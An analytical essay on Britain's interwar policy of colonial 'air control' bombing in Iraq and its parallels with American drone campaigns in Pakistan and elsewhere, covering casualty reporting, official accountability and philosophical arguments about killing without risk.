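Britain modelled its colonial air control on the campaign in Somaliland, which HistoryNet identifies as the Royal Air Force's first colonial success, before Iraq. In January 1920 the RAF sent a dozen bombers against Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a religious leader whom the British called the "Mad Mullah" and had failed to defeat in two decades. His forces collapsed within weeks, and the campaign cost Britain about £80,000. Troops had also pursued him on the ground, but the RAF claimed most of the credit. It had a strong motive to do so, because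 it had become a separate service only in April 1918 and, according to Corum's *Air Control*, was fighting for its institutional existence.

In August 1919 Britain had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops in Mesopotamia (now Iraq). *Air Power and Colonial Control* (Omissi, 1990), the standard history of the policy, describes how Winston Churchill, then the war minister, looked for a cheaper way to hold the country. In February 1920 he asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, to take on the task in return for a budget increase of five or six million pounds. Churchill had in mind a force of aircraft armed with gas bombs, with as few as 14,000 troops. His proposal is not evidence that the RAF ever dropped gas there. Trenchard's staff drew up a plan for ten squadrons.

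A revolt that summer put the plan in doubt. At its height the rebels had about 131,000 men, perhaps half of them with modern rifles. General Aylmer Haldane, who commanded the British forces, denied that aircraft alone could make committed rebels submit. Arnold Wilson, the head of the civil administration, suggested that earlier bombing had caused some of the resentment behind the revolt. But a year later Haldane told Churchill that with enough aircraft he might have stopped the rising at its first incident. His two judgments are compatible, since the threat of air attack may deter a few villages but fail against a whole region in revolt.

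At the Cairo Conference of March 1921 Churchill, by then Colonial Secretary, won support for air control from Britain's officials in the Middle East. The government adopted the scheme that August, and the RAF took command in Iraq in October 1922. Its squadrons worked with armoured cars and with the Levies, local troops in British service.

MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of the book, reports that British military spending in Iraq fell by more than 80%, from over £20 million to less than £3.5 million in 1925. Not all of the saving came from air control, because Churchill was determined to cut the garrison anyway. But without aircraft he would have had to choose between paying for more infantry and giving up much of the country.

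### From a tax demand to a bombing

Officially, bombing was the last step in a fixed procedure. A political officer reported that a tribe had defied the government. Officials summoned its leaders and set terms. If the leaders refused, the civil authorities asked for aircraft, the RAF warned the inhabitants by leaflet, and bombers attacked until the leaders gave in. The colonial under-secretary, William Ormsby-Gore, told the Commons that aircraft attacked only in reply to armed defiance or attacks on the police, and never to make people pay taxes (Hansard, 1922).

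*The Royal Air Force in Iraq* (Sluglett, 1976) reconstructs an operation that went differently. In autumn 1923 the authorities tried to collect taxes in Samawa, a district on the Euphrates, for the first time in many years. British officers could tour the district freely, and there was no sign of serious disorder. One of these officers was John Glubb, a Special Service Officer, which was the RAF's term for the intelligence officers it posted to the provinces. He found the tribes "exceptionally poor" and short of water, largely because the most powerful local sheikh had diverted the channels. He advised the government to talk to the tribes' leaders and hear their complaints.

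The Administrative Inspector, the British official responsible for the area, recommended punishment for unpaid taxes. The government moved soldiers and police into position well before anyone suggested summoning the "rebels". The Interior Ministry told the inspector not to make payment the main condition. It wrote that if bombing became necessary, "it must be for defiance of Government orders and not to increase the exchequer".

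Late in November officials summoned several sheikhs of the Bani Huchaim, a confederation of tribes, at 48 hours' notice and demanded money as a guarantee of good behaviour. Three came, and two of them confessed that they had long since lost control of their tribes. Sluglett thinks this was more than likely true, but the officials found it unsatisfactory. Nobody could produce the guarantees, so the RAF bombed the area. In two weeks the bombing killed 144 people and wounded an unspecified number.

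Ministers could still deny that the RAF bombed people for not paying taxes, because officially it had bombed them for disobeying a summons. Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary until January 1924, had doubted that there was any real difference between bombing people for not paying and bombing them for failing to come and explain why. His objection applied fully at Samawa, where the government had created the offence by issuing an order that some of the sheikhs could not carry out.

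The commander of the RAF in Iraq came close to admitting this in his report to London. He wrote that "some definite instance of insubordination" had seemed necessary before any punishment. The Deputy Chief of the Air Staff proposed cutting that passage before other departments saw the report. He feared readers might think the RAF had forced "an unnecessary and unprovoked quarrel on the people" while the country was quiet.

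Official accounts of success were much simpler. The BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq* quotes Lord Thomson, the Air Minister in 1924, on an operation in a Euphrates province the previous November. He said the chiefs refused to come in, the RAF bombed for two days, and many headmen surrendered. The date and place fit Samawa, but the length does not quite match and the BBC does not name the tribes. The quoted passage mentions no deaths.

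### Where mistakes entered

Aircrews could not tell from the air who in a camp had refused a summons. The tents of a family that had obeyed every order looked much like those of its neighbours, and nomads might have moved since an informant last saw them. *The defense of inhumanity* (Satia, 2006) describes poor visibility and mistaken targets as regular problems of air control.

The intelligence was often weak as well. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, the RAF's senior staff officer in Iraq, objected to attacks based on "indirect information by unreliable informants". *On the Partiality of Total War* (Saint-Amour, 2014) quotes the phrase from his memoir. An informant might be repeating rumours or settling a feud, and a pilot could not check. At Samawa, though, the government had good information from Glubb and from a second officer, who heard the same complaints in every guest-house he visited.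 The officials who wanted punishment already had this evidence against it, so better maps or sharper eyesight would not have helped.

Warnings also did not ensure that only the guilty suffered. William Leach, the junior air minister in Britain's first Labour government, told Parliament that the RAF had dropped bombs on five occasions in Iraq in five months and had given at least two days' notice on four of them (Hansard, 1924). A healthy family with pack animals could leave in that time, but the notice might not help someone who was ill, never saw a leaflet or could not read one.

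Air control also punished families who escaped the bombs. Leach said that the RAF had aimed at the tribes' encampments and grazing grounds. In a Note to Parliament in August 1924, quoted by Sluglett, the government said that the pressure came more from damage to morale and disruption of daily life than from casualties. J. A. Chamier, an RAF wing commander, had been blunter in 1921, when he recommended relentless attacks on houses, inhabitants, crops and cattle. People who fled in time might return to a burnt house, or have to keep their sheep off the only good pasture until their leaders submitted.

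### Collective punishment and divided approval

Air control was designed to punish groups. In 1924, the British accused the Mahsuds, a mountain people on India's North-West Frontier, of several outrages and demanded that they give up rifles and return Hindus who had been kidnapped and sold. According to Hansard, three of the four sections of the tribe complied, and the RAF bombed and machine-gunned two villages after the fourth did not. Villagers who had kidnapped nobody could still lose their houses, because the RAF expected them to put pressure on the kidnappers. This assumed that they had some influence over the kidnappers.

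Several offices shared each decision in Iraq. A local official made the accusation, the Iraqi government asked for help, and the RAF commander, who answered to Britain's High Commissioner rather than the Air Ministry, sent the aircraft. Ormsby-Gore said that the British authorities had sole control of air action and acted at the request of the Arab government. Each party could therefore blame another. A pilot could say that civil officials had judged the tribe defiant, the officials could say that they had not chosen the bombs, and ministers in London could say that the Iraqis had asked for them. But the British had put King Faisal on the Iraqi throne, and Colonial Secretary Leo Amery remarked in 1925 that Faisal's government would fall to pieces without British aeroplanes.

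Under the procedures that ministers described, villagers had no hearing before a raid and no court to complain to afterwards. The League accepted petitions from people in mandates, but required them to send these through the governing power, which in this case had bombed them. Saint-Amour argues that interwar governments reserved the status of war for conflicts between states and treated colonial bombing as police work. People under colonial rule could not declare war on Britain, so they did not get the protection that states had under the rules of warfare. British diplomats tried to preserve this arrangement at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932–33, where they proposed abolishing military air forces except those needed "for police purposes in certain outlying regions".

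### What Parliament could find out

On 27 November 1922 Ormsby-Gore assured MPs that casualties in Iraq had been few. The next day Joseph Kenworthy, a Liberal MP and former naval officer, pressed him on how many raids there had been (Hansard, 1922). Ormsby-Gore replied that he had found no record of the number and had asked for statistics, so it is hard to see how he could have known that casualties were few.

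In April 1923, the Air Secretary, Samuel Hoare, told the Commons that the RAF had carried out nine punitive expeditions in Iraq and southern Kurdistan in a year (Hansard, 1923). He could give the number of deaths on his own side but not among the tribes, although he thought it "certain" that using aircraft instead of troops had reduced the loss of life.

| Period | Air action in Iraq | RAF casualties | Casualties among those attacked |
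|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 28 March 1923 | Nine punitive expeditions | 3 killed, 1 injured | "Not possible" to give particulars |
| Winter 1923–24, Samawa | One large operation | Not stated | 144 killed, number of wounded unknown |
| Five months to July 1924 | Bombs dropped on five occasions | None | None reported to Air Headquarters |

The figures in the last row come from Leach. George Lansbury, a Labour MP who attacked the policy under both governments, objected that only the airmen were present to know whether anyone had been killed. A week later he asked how many houses and animals the RAF had destroyed, and Leach could not give a figure for either. Lansbury then asked how airmen who could not tell what they had damaged knew they had hurt nobody. Leach answered that he could speak only from the information he had.

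Some of those raids may have killed nobody, since they came after two days' warning. But a crew's report of no casualties is weak evidence when no one checked on the ground. The count at Samawa suggests that officials could sometimes find out whether a raid had killed anyone.

In February 1924 the Colonial Secretary, J. H. Thomas, denied that the RAF had ever bombed people in Iraq to make them pay taxes (Hansard, 1924). Four days later he repeated the denial and added that London received a full statement whenever officials authorised the use of aircraft against tribes (Hansard, 1924). If so, reporting had improved since Ormsby-Gore's search for records, but the proposed cuts to the Samawa report suggest that such a statement might be incomplete by the time it reached another department. MPs heard the same denial again in March (Hansard, 1924).

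In June 1924, when Lansbury's Labour Party was in office, Hoare, by then in opposition, asked Leach whether he was carrying out the policy that Labour members had condemned. According to Hansard, Leach said that he could not honestly claim to have changed it. Ministers from both parties had answered questions in Parliament, but none of them had to show that a particular raid was justified.

### The claim that bombing saved lives

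Officials had a serious argument for air control, which was that aircraft might well kill fewer people than a column of infantry. Soldiers also burned villages, and they lost men of their own fighting through them on foot. Trenchard argued that tribesmen with nobody to shoot at and no rifles to loot would soon give in. Ormsby-Gore said that the threat of bombing alone usually worked. He also passed on the High Commissioner's view that air action on the Euphrates had saved far more lives than it had taken, by restoring order and preventing fights between tribes.

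Leach told MPs that tribal raiders had crossed into Iraq in March 1924 and killed 146 men and 127 women and children. When Lansbury asked, Leach conceded that the RAF had never bombed the tribe responsible, which had escaped over the border. The massacre showed that Iraqis needed protection, but it could not justify bombing other tribes for other reasons.

The comparison with infantry also assumes that the government would have sent troops if it had no aircraft. At Samawa, Glubb had offered a discussion of water and taxes as the alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ground expedition kills 200 people and an air operation kills 100. Aircraft save lives if each air operation replaces an expedition. But if aircraft are so cheap and safe that officials order three operations where they would have sent one expedition, 300 people die instead of 200. Nobody kept the counts needed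 to replace these numbers with real ones, but Sluglett found that officials in Iraq did come to prefer a quick air attack to the slower work of investigating grievances.

### Charlton's protest

Charlton arrived in Iraq around the start of 1923, having served with distinction in the Boer War and flown in the First World War. Early in his posting he visited a hospital in Diwaniya and found patients whom the RAF had wounded in a recent punitive raid. In his 1931 memoir, written in the third person, he recalled his shock that the same people could deserve sudden death one moment and careful nursing the next. When he asked further, he learned that a bomb in Iraq was more or less "the equivalent of a police truncheon at home".

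Charlton later protested to his superior, John Salmond, about a planned attack on an uncooperative sheikh. Salmond would not change his mind, and the raids killed many civilians. Charlton then asked to be relieved on grounds of conscience, and Salmond sent him back to London under the pretence of official business. Trenchard told him that there would be no inquiry into his request. He also said that Charlton would never again serve in an overseas mandate, but that his career would not otherwise suffer. In 1928 the Air Ministry told Charlton that he would receive no further promotion or appointment.

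According to Saint-Amour, other officers also raised moral doubts with their superiors, but Charlton was the only one of his generation to resign in protest and publish his criticism. He gave up his post but kept his commission, and his account did not reach the public until eight years later. Without an inquiry, nobody had to test his claims about the informants or establish how many people the raids had killed.

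He condemned bombing only as a way of policing people with whom Britain was at peace, and accepted it in declared war or against open rebellion. In the 1930s he wrote books that took the mass killing of civilians in the next European war for granted. One of them, from 1938, discussed which women and children it would be most useful to kill. Because he had so few scruples about air war in general, he is, if anything, a more credible witness that the RAF's practice in Iraq was hard to defend.

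### Omissi and Satia on why it lasted

Omissi judges air control largely by whether it held territory cheaply, and he finds that it did. By 1925, he writes, it had clearly maintained British influence in Iraq without the expense of an army garrison. MERIP adds that aircraft ended the protection that deserts, swamps and mountains had given peoples such as the Nuer in Sudan and the Bedouin in Arabia. Britain set up similar schemes in Palestine in 1922 and Aden in 1928, and used bombers against rioters in Egypt and nomads in Somaliland. Omissi attributes much of this spread to competition for money. The Treasury was cutting every service's budget, so the Air Ministry wanted more territory to police.

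The later record at Samawa supports him up to a point. In 1925 small police columns with aircraft overhead counted the district's sheep for taxation and met no resistance. In 1930 an intelligence officer wrote that whole sections of the tribes might help their criminal relatives against the police if they did not fear the bombers. People were obeying, but by the officer's account the government still could not rely on their consent.

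In her 2006 article, Satia argues that the British came to find such a policy acceptable because officers and officials imagined "Arabia" as a mysterious, almost biblical land outside the ordinary world, whose people were used to violence and met it with fatalism. Intelligence officers prided themselves on understanding this land by intuition, so a lack of hard facts troubled them less than it should have. Mistakes also seemed to matter less, because a bomb on the wrong camp could still spread fear. On her account, many of those who called air control humane believed that Arabs experienced bombing differently from Europeans, so the claim was not simply a lie told to Parliament.

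Trenchard contrasted air control with the losses that infantry patrols suffered in "uncivilized countries". Leach, a Labour minister, spoke of areas "where violence is habitual" and partly blamed the massacre of March 1924 on the "natural turbulence of the tribes". Britain applied a different standard at home. MERIP notes that some people suggested using air control against strikers and the Irish, but that Britain never used it in the British Isles, even though saving money mattered there too.

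Ideas about Arabia cannot fully explain air control, however, because the RAF also bombed Mahsuds and Somalis. The Air Ministry's need for work explains that spread better, and contempt for colonial subjects extended beyond Arabia. But Satia (2014), who argues in *Drones* that American drone campaigns continue this colonial practice, points out that Britain meant air control to be permanent only in Iraq. Budgets explain well why the RAF offered to police Iraq, but they don't explain as well why so few officials asked whether bombing was a tolerable way to govern a country year after year.

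Air control outlived British rule in Iraq, which became independent in 1932. During a rising on the Euphrates in 1935, the Iraqi army urgently asked for the RAF's help. The RAF made aircraft ready, and a British adviser thought its reconnaissance flights had helped contain the revolt by persuading the tribes that Britain was on the government's side. Aymenn Jawad's *Air Control over the Tribes* describes a book on the benefits and methods of air control that the Iraqi Ministry of Defence issued the same year. The ministry marked the book secret and restricted it to air force officers and administrators.

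## What one-sided air war changes today

American drones began striking Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004, in the same mountains where the RAF had bombed the Mahsuds eighty years earlier. Both campaigns were asymmetric, meaning that one side could strike with little risk to its own forces and the other could not strike back in the same way. Some scholars argue that the campaigns also share assumptions about the people living there, and that these assumptions still affect whom drone crews identify as enemies. If they are right, some misidentifications will continue even with better cameras.

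### The argument for continuity

Satia bases her case more on people and ideas than on aircraft. British airmen left a flattering account of air control. The RAF marshal John Slessor defended it in 1957, and Glubb insisted into the 1980s that it had rested on "persuasion and love". Military historians cited such men as experts, and US Air Force writers on counterinsurgency cited the historians. This is evidence that American officers read about air control and often admired it, but not that anyone ordered a strike because of it.

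Satia finds a closer resemblance in the treatment of adult men. In 1932 Britain's High Commissioner in Iraq argued that "civilian population" meant something different there, since "the whole of its male population are potential fighters". She writes that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. Either assumption lets a government report fewer civilian deaths, because it doesn't count the men killed as civilians.

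Satia also thinks that general fear is the unspoken basis of drone warfare, as it was of air control. The Air Ministry answered complaints about inaccuracy with the theory that villagers would behave if each believed the pilot was looking at him. Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, reported from Iraq in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a full-sized village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Satia's modern evidence is weaker. She cites low passes that the US Air Force calls a "show of force", but the Air Force presented these as an improvement on the strikes it had relied on earlier.

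In *A Theory of the Drone* (2013), the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou compares drone warfare to a manhunt. He argues that combat needs two sides that can hurt each other, whereas a drone crew pursues someone whose main defence is to hide. A hunter follows the prey wherever it goes, so on his account the battlefield moves across borders with the hunted person. This describes the search for a known al-Qaeda leader well, but it fits Uruzgan less well, because soldiers on the ground there believed they were about to be attacked.

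The geographer Derek Gregory asks how such hunting comes to seem normal in a place. *Dirty dancing* (Gregory, 2016) begins with Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, lying on the roof of his father-in-law's farmhouse in South Waziristan on an August evening in 2009. Gregory sets Mehsud's death beside that of Mamana Bibi, a village midwife. He explains in *The Last Dance* that he wants to know what kind of space the tribal areas had to become for drones to kill two such different people there.

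Gregory (2012), in *Moving targets and violent geographies*, calls the whole history of bombing "profoundly racialized", not just the bombing of colonies, and mentions a 1943 Walt Disney film that advocated the wholesale destruction of Japan from the air. Japan had its own air force, so contempt for the people being bombed does not depend on their being unable to fight back.

### A test in Pakistan's tribal areas

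Colonial law survived longer in the tribal areas than in most places where Britain had used air control. Under the Frontier Crimes Regulation of 1901, an official called a political agent could fine a whole tribe, seize its property or arrest its members for what one of them had done. Pakistan kept the regulation after independence. Article 247 of its 1973 constitution also barred the Supreme Court and the high courts from exercising jurisdiction in the tribal areas, and acts of parliament did not apply there unless the president ordered it. These arrangements lasted until May 2018. Tahir (2015) traces the division between "settled" districts and tribal areas to colonial rule and the decades of politics that followed, and notes that outsiders have consistently called the tribal areas "lawless".

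A family that lost someone to a drone before 2018 therefore had little hope of a hearing in an ordinary court, much like the villagers the RAF bombed. The political agent who governed the family had inherited a system that held a tribe responsible for its members' actions. Geographical Imaginations' *The scene of the crime* describes a local narrative of air attack that stretches back, at least in memory, to British bombing in the 1920s and 1930s.

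The regulation explains the lack of a remedy better than it explains the strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the campaign, counted 128 American strikes in Pakistan in 2010 and three in 2016. The same law was in force in both years, but American policy, the number of al-Qaeda targets and relations with Pakistan had changed.

Pakistan's government also took part in the violence. Officials in Islamabad privately approved many American strikes while condemning them in public, which is the "dirty dancing" of Gregory's title. Pakistan also bombed the area itself. According to Geographical Imaginations' *The Federal Administration of Military Violence*, the Bureau tracked 15 strikes by Pakistani helicopters and F-16s between December 2013 and June 2014, during a pause in the American campaign. These strikes killed 291 to 540 people, 16 to 112 of them civilians.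 That is roughly 19 to 36 deaths per strike, compared with 6 to 9 for American drones in Pakistan, based on the Bureau's totals. The comparison is rough because what the Bureau recorded as one Pakistani strike may have involved several aircraft, but Pakistan's strikes were hardly less deadly than American ones, even though its government had strong political reasons to know its own citizens.

Critics of the continuity argument can point to other differences. Today's law prohibits attacks aimed at civilians and requires precautions that no treaty imposed on the RAF in 1924. A Hellfire missile can destroy one car, whereas RAF crews aimed at encampments and grazing grounds. Britain wanted tribes to obey, pay and hand over rifles, and a tribe that gave in could expect the bombing to stop. The United States mostly wanted to kill members of armed groups, and a man on a target list has no obvious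 way to surrender to a drone. In this respect modern practice is harsher on the targeted individual, although it threatens fewer of his neighbours.

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher who defends drones, places them in a different history. In a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he calls them an extension of a long effort to remove the warrior "ever farther from his foe". That history includes bows and artillery as well as colonial bombers. Satia also thinks fighting from a distance is old. She concedes that precision targeting was impossible in the 1920s, and that the US Air Force in Afghanistan had lawyers review strikes and published casualty figures close to the independent counts. But she replies that people in the region judge a strike by its history and by the secrecy of the CIA's campaign, regardless of what the Air Force does better.

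Satia also predicts that drones will fail because air control failed and the people under the drones remember it. The evidence is mixed. Several former American commanders and intelligence officials have warned that strikes create enemies. But *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) found that strikes between 2007 and 2011 were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks. The study compared weeks and districts, so it could miss resentment that took years to have an effect. The British example is also unclear, since the revolution Satia cites as proof of failure came in 1958, 26 years after Iraq's independence.

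The continuity argument is strongest on who counts as a civilian and who is listened to, and weaker at explaining why governments started or stopped bombing.

### What changes when the crew is safe

Risk to a pilot gives a government a reason to ask whether a strike is worth it. Using a drone removes that reason and can also remove a legal check. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations over Libya did not count, partly because American forces faced so little danger. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that the Trump administration had made a similar argument about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Drones carried out most of those strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. In both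 cases officials made the argument after the strikes had begun, so we cannot conclude that they would have held back without it, but it meant they did not have to persuade Congress.

Safety can also make a crew more careful, because nobody is shooting at them and they can wait. The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul waited for hours, but they were still afraid because they were trying to protect other Americans who were in danger.

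As Uruzgan showed, crews seldom learn why people act as they do, even after watching them for hours. Under air control, the British at least posted officers like Glubb to the provinces, where they could ask, though at Samawa their superiors ignored the answers. In Waziristan the United States had few of its own people on the ground who could ask, so it depended on intercepted calls, paid informants and Pakistani officials with their own interests.

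This matters most for signature strikes, which target unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. In Satia's examples, a man could fit the pattern by visiting a compound that al-Qaeda was known to use, or just by meeting other men of fighting age. On 17 March 2011 an American drone fired on about 40 men in the town of Datta Khel in North Waziristan. According to *Living Under Drones* (2012), a study by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, they were elders and others holding a council to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, and they had told the local military post about it ten days earlier. American officials insisted that the dead were militants. A few Taliban members do seem to have attended, which was to be expected because the Taliban was involved in local disputes. The drone's camera could show that men had gathered, but not the subject of their meeting,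 which was what made most of them civilians.

False alarms can outnumber correct identifications here too. Suppose a district has 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters, and a pattern of behaviour fits 80% of the fighters and only 2% of the others. The pattern fits 80 fighters and 198 other men, so about 71% of the men it fits are not fighters. Watching longer helps only if analysts look for behaviour that distinguishes fighters from their neighbours. Carrying a rifle is poor evidence that a man is a fighter in Waziristan, where many men own one.

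A presumption about adult men can then hide the mistake. If a missile kills six men and the attacker can identify only two as fighters, analysts who presume that the other four were fighters too will record no civilian deaths, while analysts who require positive evidence will record up to four civilians or people of unknown status. The American government disputes that it used such a presumption. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that all military-aged males near a target were deemed combatants. The statement did not disclose what evidence analysts needed to call an unidentified man a combatant, so outsiders cannot tell how much the practice differed from what Satia describes.

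### Official and independent counts

The same statement gave the first official totals for American strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", mainly in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Its figures were far lower than those of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. New America, a Washington think tank that kept its own database, also counted fewer civilians in Pakistan than the Bureau did.

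| Source | Strikes covered | Total killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 strikes outside active hostilities, 2009–2015 | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 |
| The Bureau | The same campaigns and years | – | 380–801 |
| The Bureau | 430 strikes in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |
| New America | 414 strikes in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303 |

For the same campaigns and years, the Bureau's counts of civilian deaths are six to seven times as high as the government's. Their total death counts for Pakistan are much closer, so they disagree mainly about how many of the dead were civilians.

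Each method has a weakness that the other could partly correct. The Bureau and New America relied mostly on press reports, which often repeated anonymous Pakistani officials' descriptions of the victims. Reporters could seldom reach the tribal areas, and militants sometimes sealed off the site. Every newspaper might therefore call a dead civilian a "militant", though a militant's relatives also had reasons to call him a farmer. The government had video, intercepts and informants that newsrooms could not see, but it rarely sent anyone to the site. It published totals without listing the strikes, so nobody outside the government could check individual cases.

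Some drone strike deaths might never be recorded in a database, because people with first-hand knowledge could find it hard to reach anyone who was counting. Geographical Imaginations' *Counting casualties and making casualties count* retells Madiha Tahir's interview with Mir Azad, who travelled 500 difficult miles across Waziristan to report that American drones had killed two of his cousins in July 2015.

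For *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), Amnesty International investigated five incidents through interviews, satellite images and photographs of wreckage, and concluded that American strikes had killed 14 civilians. Until then, US Africa Command had maintained that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. Two weeks later it acknowledged that a strike outside those five incidents had killed two. Amnesty chose incidents about which it had received allegations, so its results do not give a rate of civilian deaths for all strikes. They do show that the command could report zero civilian deaths for years without anyone having established that the figure was true.

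### The Pentagon's own files

Much better evidence on official inquiries comes from the journalist Azmat Khan, who obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 of these assessments, dating from September 2014 to January 2018, in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, published in The New York Times. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. The campaign used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so the files concern one-sided air war in general.

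Khan also visited more than 100 casualty sites. According to the files, military investigators had visited a site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They worked mostly from strike logs and video, the same kinds of evidence that had led to the strike. If a family had stayed indoors throughout the surveillance, the video would not show them before the strike, and perhaps not afterwards either. An investigator could watch it carefully and honestly conclude that the report of casualties was not credible.

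In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported that they had killed 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where farmers and their families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died. The military had acknowledged killing far fewer civilians, who it said were mixed in with fighters. Her higher figure relies on accounts survivors gave years later, which can contain errors, but the military had not gone there to interview survivors.

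None of the records she received included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. That is less surprising than it sounds, because assessments were meant to decide whether a report of casualties was credible, not to try anyone. It is more surprising that so few assessments led to further inquiry. If an officer repeatedly mistook civilians for fighters, he and his superiors might never have learned of it.

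In an asymmetric air war, the side that controls the ground can usually inspect a bombed site, but it is rarely the side that did the bombing. American forces and their partners later held Mosul and Raqqa, where many of the strikes had taken place, yet investigators mostly did not go to those cities even when they could have. The problem has returned in the Iran war, where the United States cannot reach the sites, although a United Nations mission examined Minab without waiting for the Pentagon's report.

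### Whether soldiers may kill without risk

The philosophical dispute is about killing combatants, not civilians. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Yale law professor Paul Kahn argues that using force without risk to oneself strains the traditional justification of combat. His objection would apply even if every drone strike hit only enemy fighters. Without reciprocal risk, he argues, war must become policing, with different rules and institutions.

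Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that soldiers may kill one another because each endangers the other, so each acts in self-defence. This holds even though soldiers on both sides are ordinarily innocent, in the sense that they did not start the war and have done their opponents no personal wrong. If one side can kill without any danger to itself, its soldiers lose that justification. Kaempf applies this argument to whole wars, not single shots, so a sniper who kills from hiding does not refute it. His clearest example is NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, in which the United States suffered no combat deaths. He accepts that no war has ever been perfectly equal, and he does not specify how unequal a war must become before one side loses its permission to kill.

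The philosopher Jennifer Kling reaches a related conclusion from the meaning of "war". She argues that a conflict is a war only if both sides can fight back to some recognisable degree, and that otherwise it is slaughter.

The best reply to Kahn is that people may kill in defence of others. A police marksman may shoot a gunman who is threatening hostages, even though the marksman is in no danger. If the vehicles in Uruzgan had carried fighters going to attack the soldiers at Khod, the crew in Nevada would have been justified in helping without being at risk themselves. The law does not require mutual risk either. During the First World War, the English poet Robert Graves declined to shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing. Olsthoorn (2022) observes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that such a soldier is still a lawful target.

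This reply refutes the claim that riskless killing is always wrong, but part of Kahn's argument still stands. A marksman must have good reason to believe that the particular person being targeted threatens someone. The crew that fired at Datta Khel knew far less about most of the men in the council. When no friendly troops or civilians nearby are in danger, justifying a strike as defence of others requires evidence about individuals, which a pattern of behaviour seldom provides.

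Strawser, by contrast, argues for a duty to use drones. His 2010 article *Moral Predators* relies on a principle of unnecessary risk. A commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not choose a means that exposes that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. A drone protects its pilot better than a crewed aircraft does, so if the strike is justified and all else is equal, the commander ought to use the drone.

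With those conditions the principle is hard to reject, since few people would send a pilot into danger for no benefit. The most serious objection is that "all else is equal" limits Strawser's comparison to a drone and a crewed aircraft carrying out the same strike. Olsthoorn points out that governments also use drones where they would not have sent crewed aircraft, and that in those cases drones cause more civilian casualties than using no force would. Strawser can rightly answer that his principle does not cover unjustified strikes, but a commander with a safe and cheap weapon will have more occasions to misjudge which strikes are justified, a problem the principle does not address.

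Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm to them, accepting some risk to themselves where necessary. Jeff McMahan argues that NATO killed more civilians in Kosovo than it would have if its aircraft had flown lower and, in particular, if it had sent ground troops. Some of the dead were the Albanians it had come to protect. Drones partly remove this conflict between protecting aircrews and protecting civilians, because they can fly low and slowly with nobody aboard. As Olsthoorn notes, replacing them with low-flying crewed aircraft could put both the pilots and the people below in more danger, merely to prove the pilots' courage.

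Risk to soldiers is worth accepting when it provides information or a choice that a drone cannot. Searching the vehicles in Uruzgan would have been such a risk. Strawser's wording allows for it, so he and Walzer disagree less about what a commander should have done there than their conclusions suggest. They mainly disagree about how much danger a soldier must accept to spare a stranger, which neither quantifies.

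### What the war in Ukraine adds

In Ukraine both sides use drones heavily, and the three-to-six-person crews that CSIS describes usually work within range of enemy drones that are looking for them. If one-sidedness were the main reason drones kill civilians, such a war ought to be less dangerous to civilians. Yet in *Deadly Drones*, the United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2025) verified 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. These are minimum figures, and the mission had much better access to Ukrainian-held territory than to Russian-occupied areas.

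Many of these drones carry cameras that give the pilot a close view until impact. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had used them to attack civilians systematically in and around Kherson, a city across the Dnipro river from Russian troops. The commission had examined hundreds of videos and interviewed survivors and witnesses. It classified the killings as crimes against humanity and described a campaign to spread terror and drive people from their homes. The pilots were not mistaking civilians for fighters, so the mechanisms behind Datta Khel do not explain these attacks. Their purpose is closer to the Air Ministry's theory of fear, although in this war the victims' army also has drones.

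A defender of the continuity argument could reply that Russia once ruled Ukraine as part of an empire and that its leaders deny Ukraine is a separate nation. That may help explain why Russia is willing to terrorise Kherson, but it cannot be an effect of one-sided air power. The two armies' ability to hurt each other also does not protect a woman waiting at a bus stop, who cannot hit back at a pilot across the river. Archambault (2021) argues in *Making Drone Violence Strategic* that armed drones construct and manipulate remoteness, and in Kherson a few kilometres of water were enough to create it.

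The war also complicates Kahn's argument. The Hungarian colonel Attila Tarjáni discussed that argument in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona* ("The paradox of riskless war"), a 2025 article on robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. Kahn's argument depends on combatants being in danger, which equal weapons do not guarantee. If two equal armies someday fought mainly with remote machines, the operators on both sides could be fairly safe. By Kahn's reasoning, neither side's operators would then have the usual permission to kill the other's, although the war would be perfectly symmetrical.

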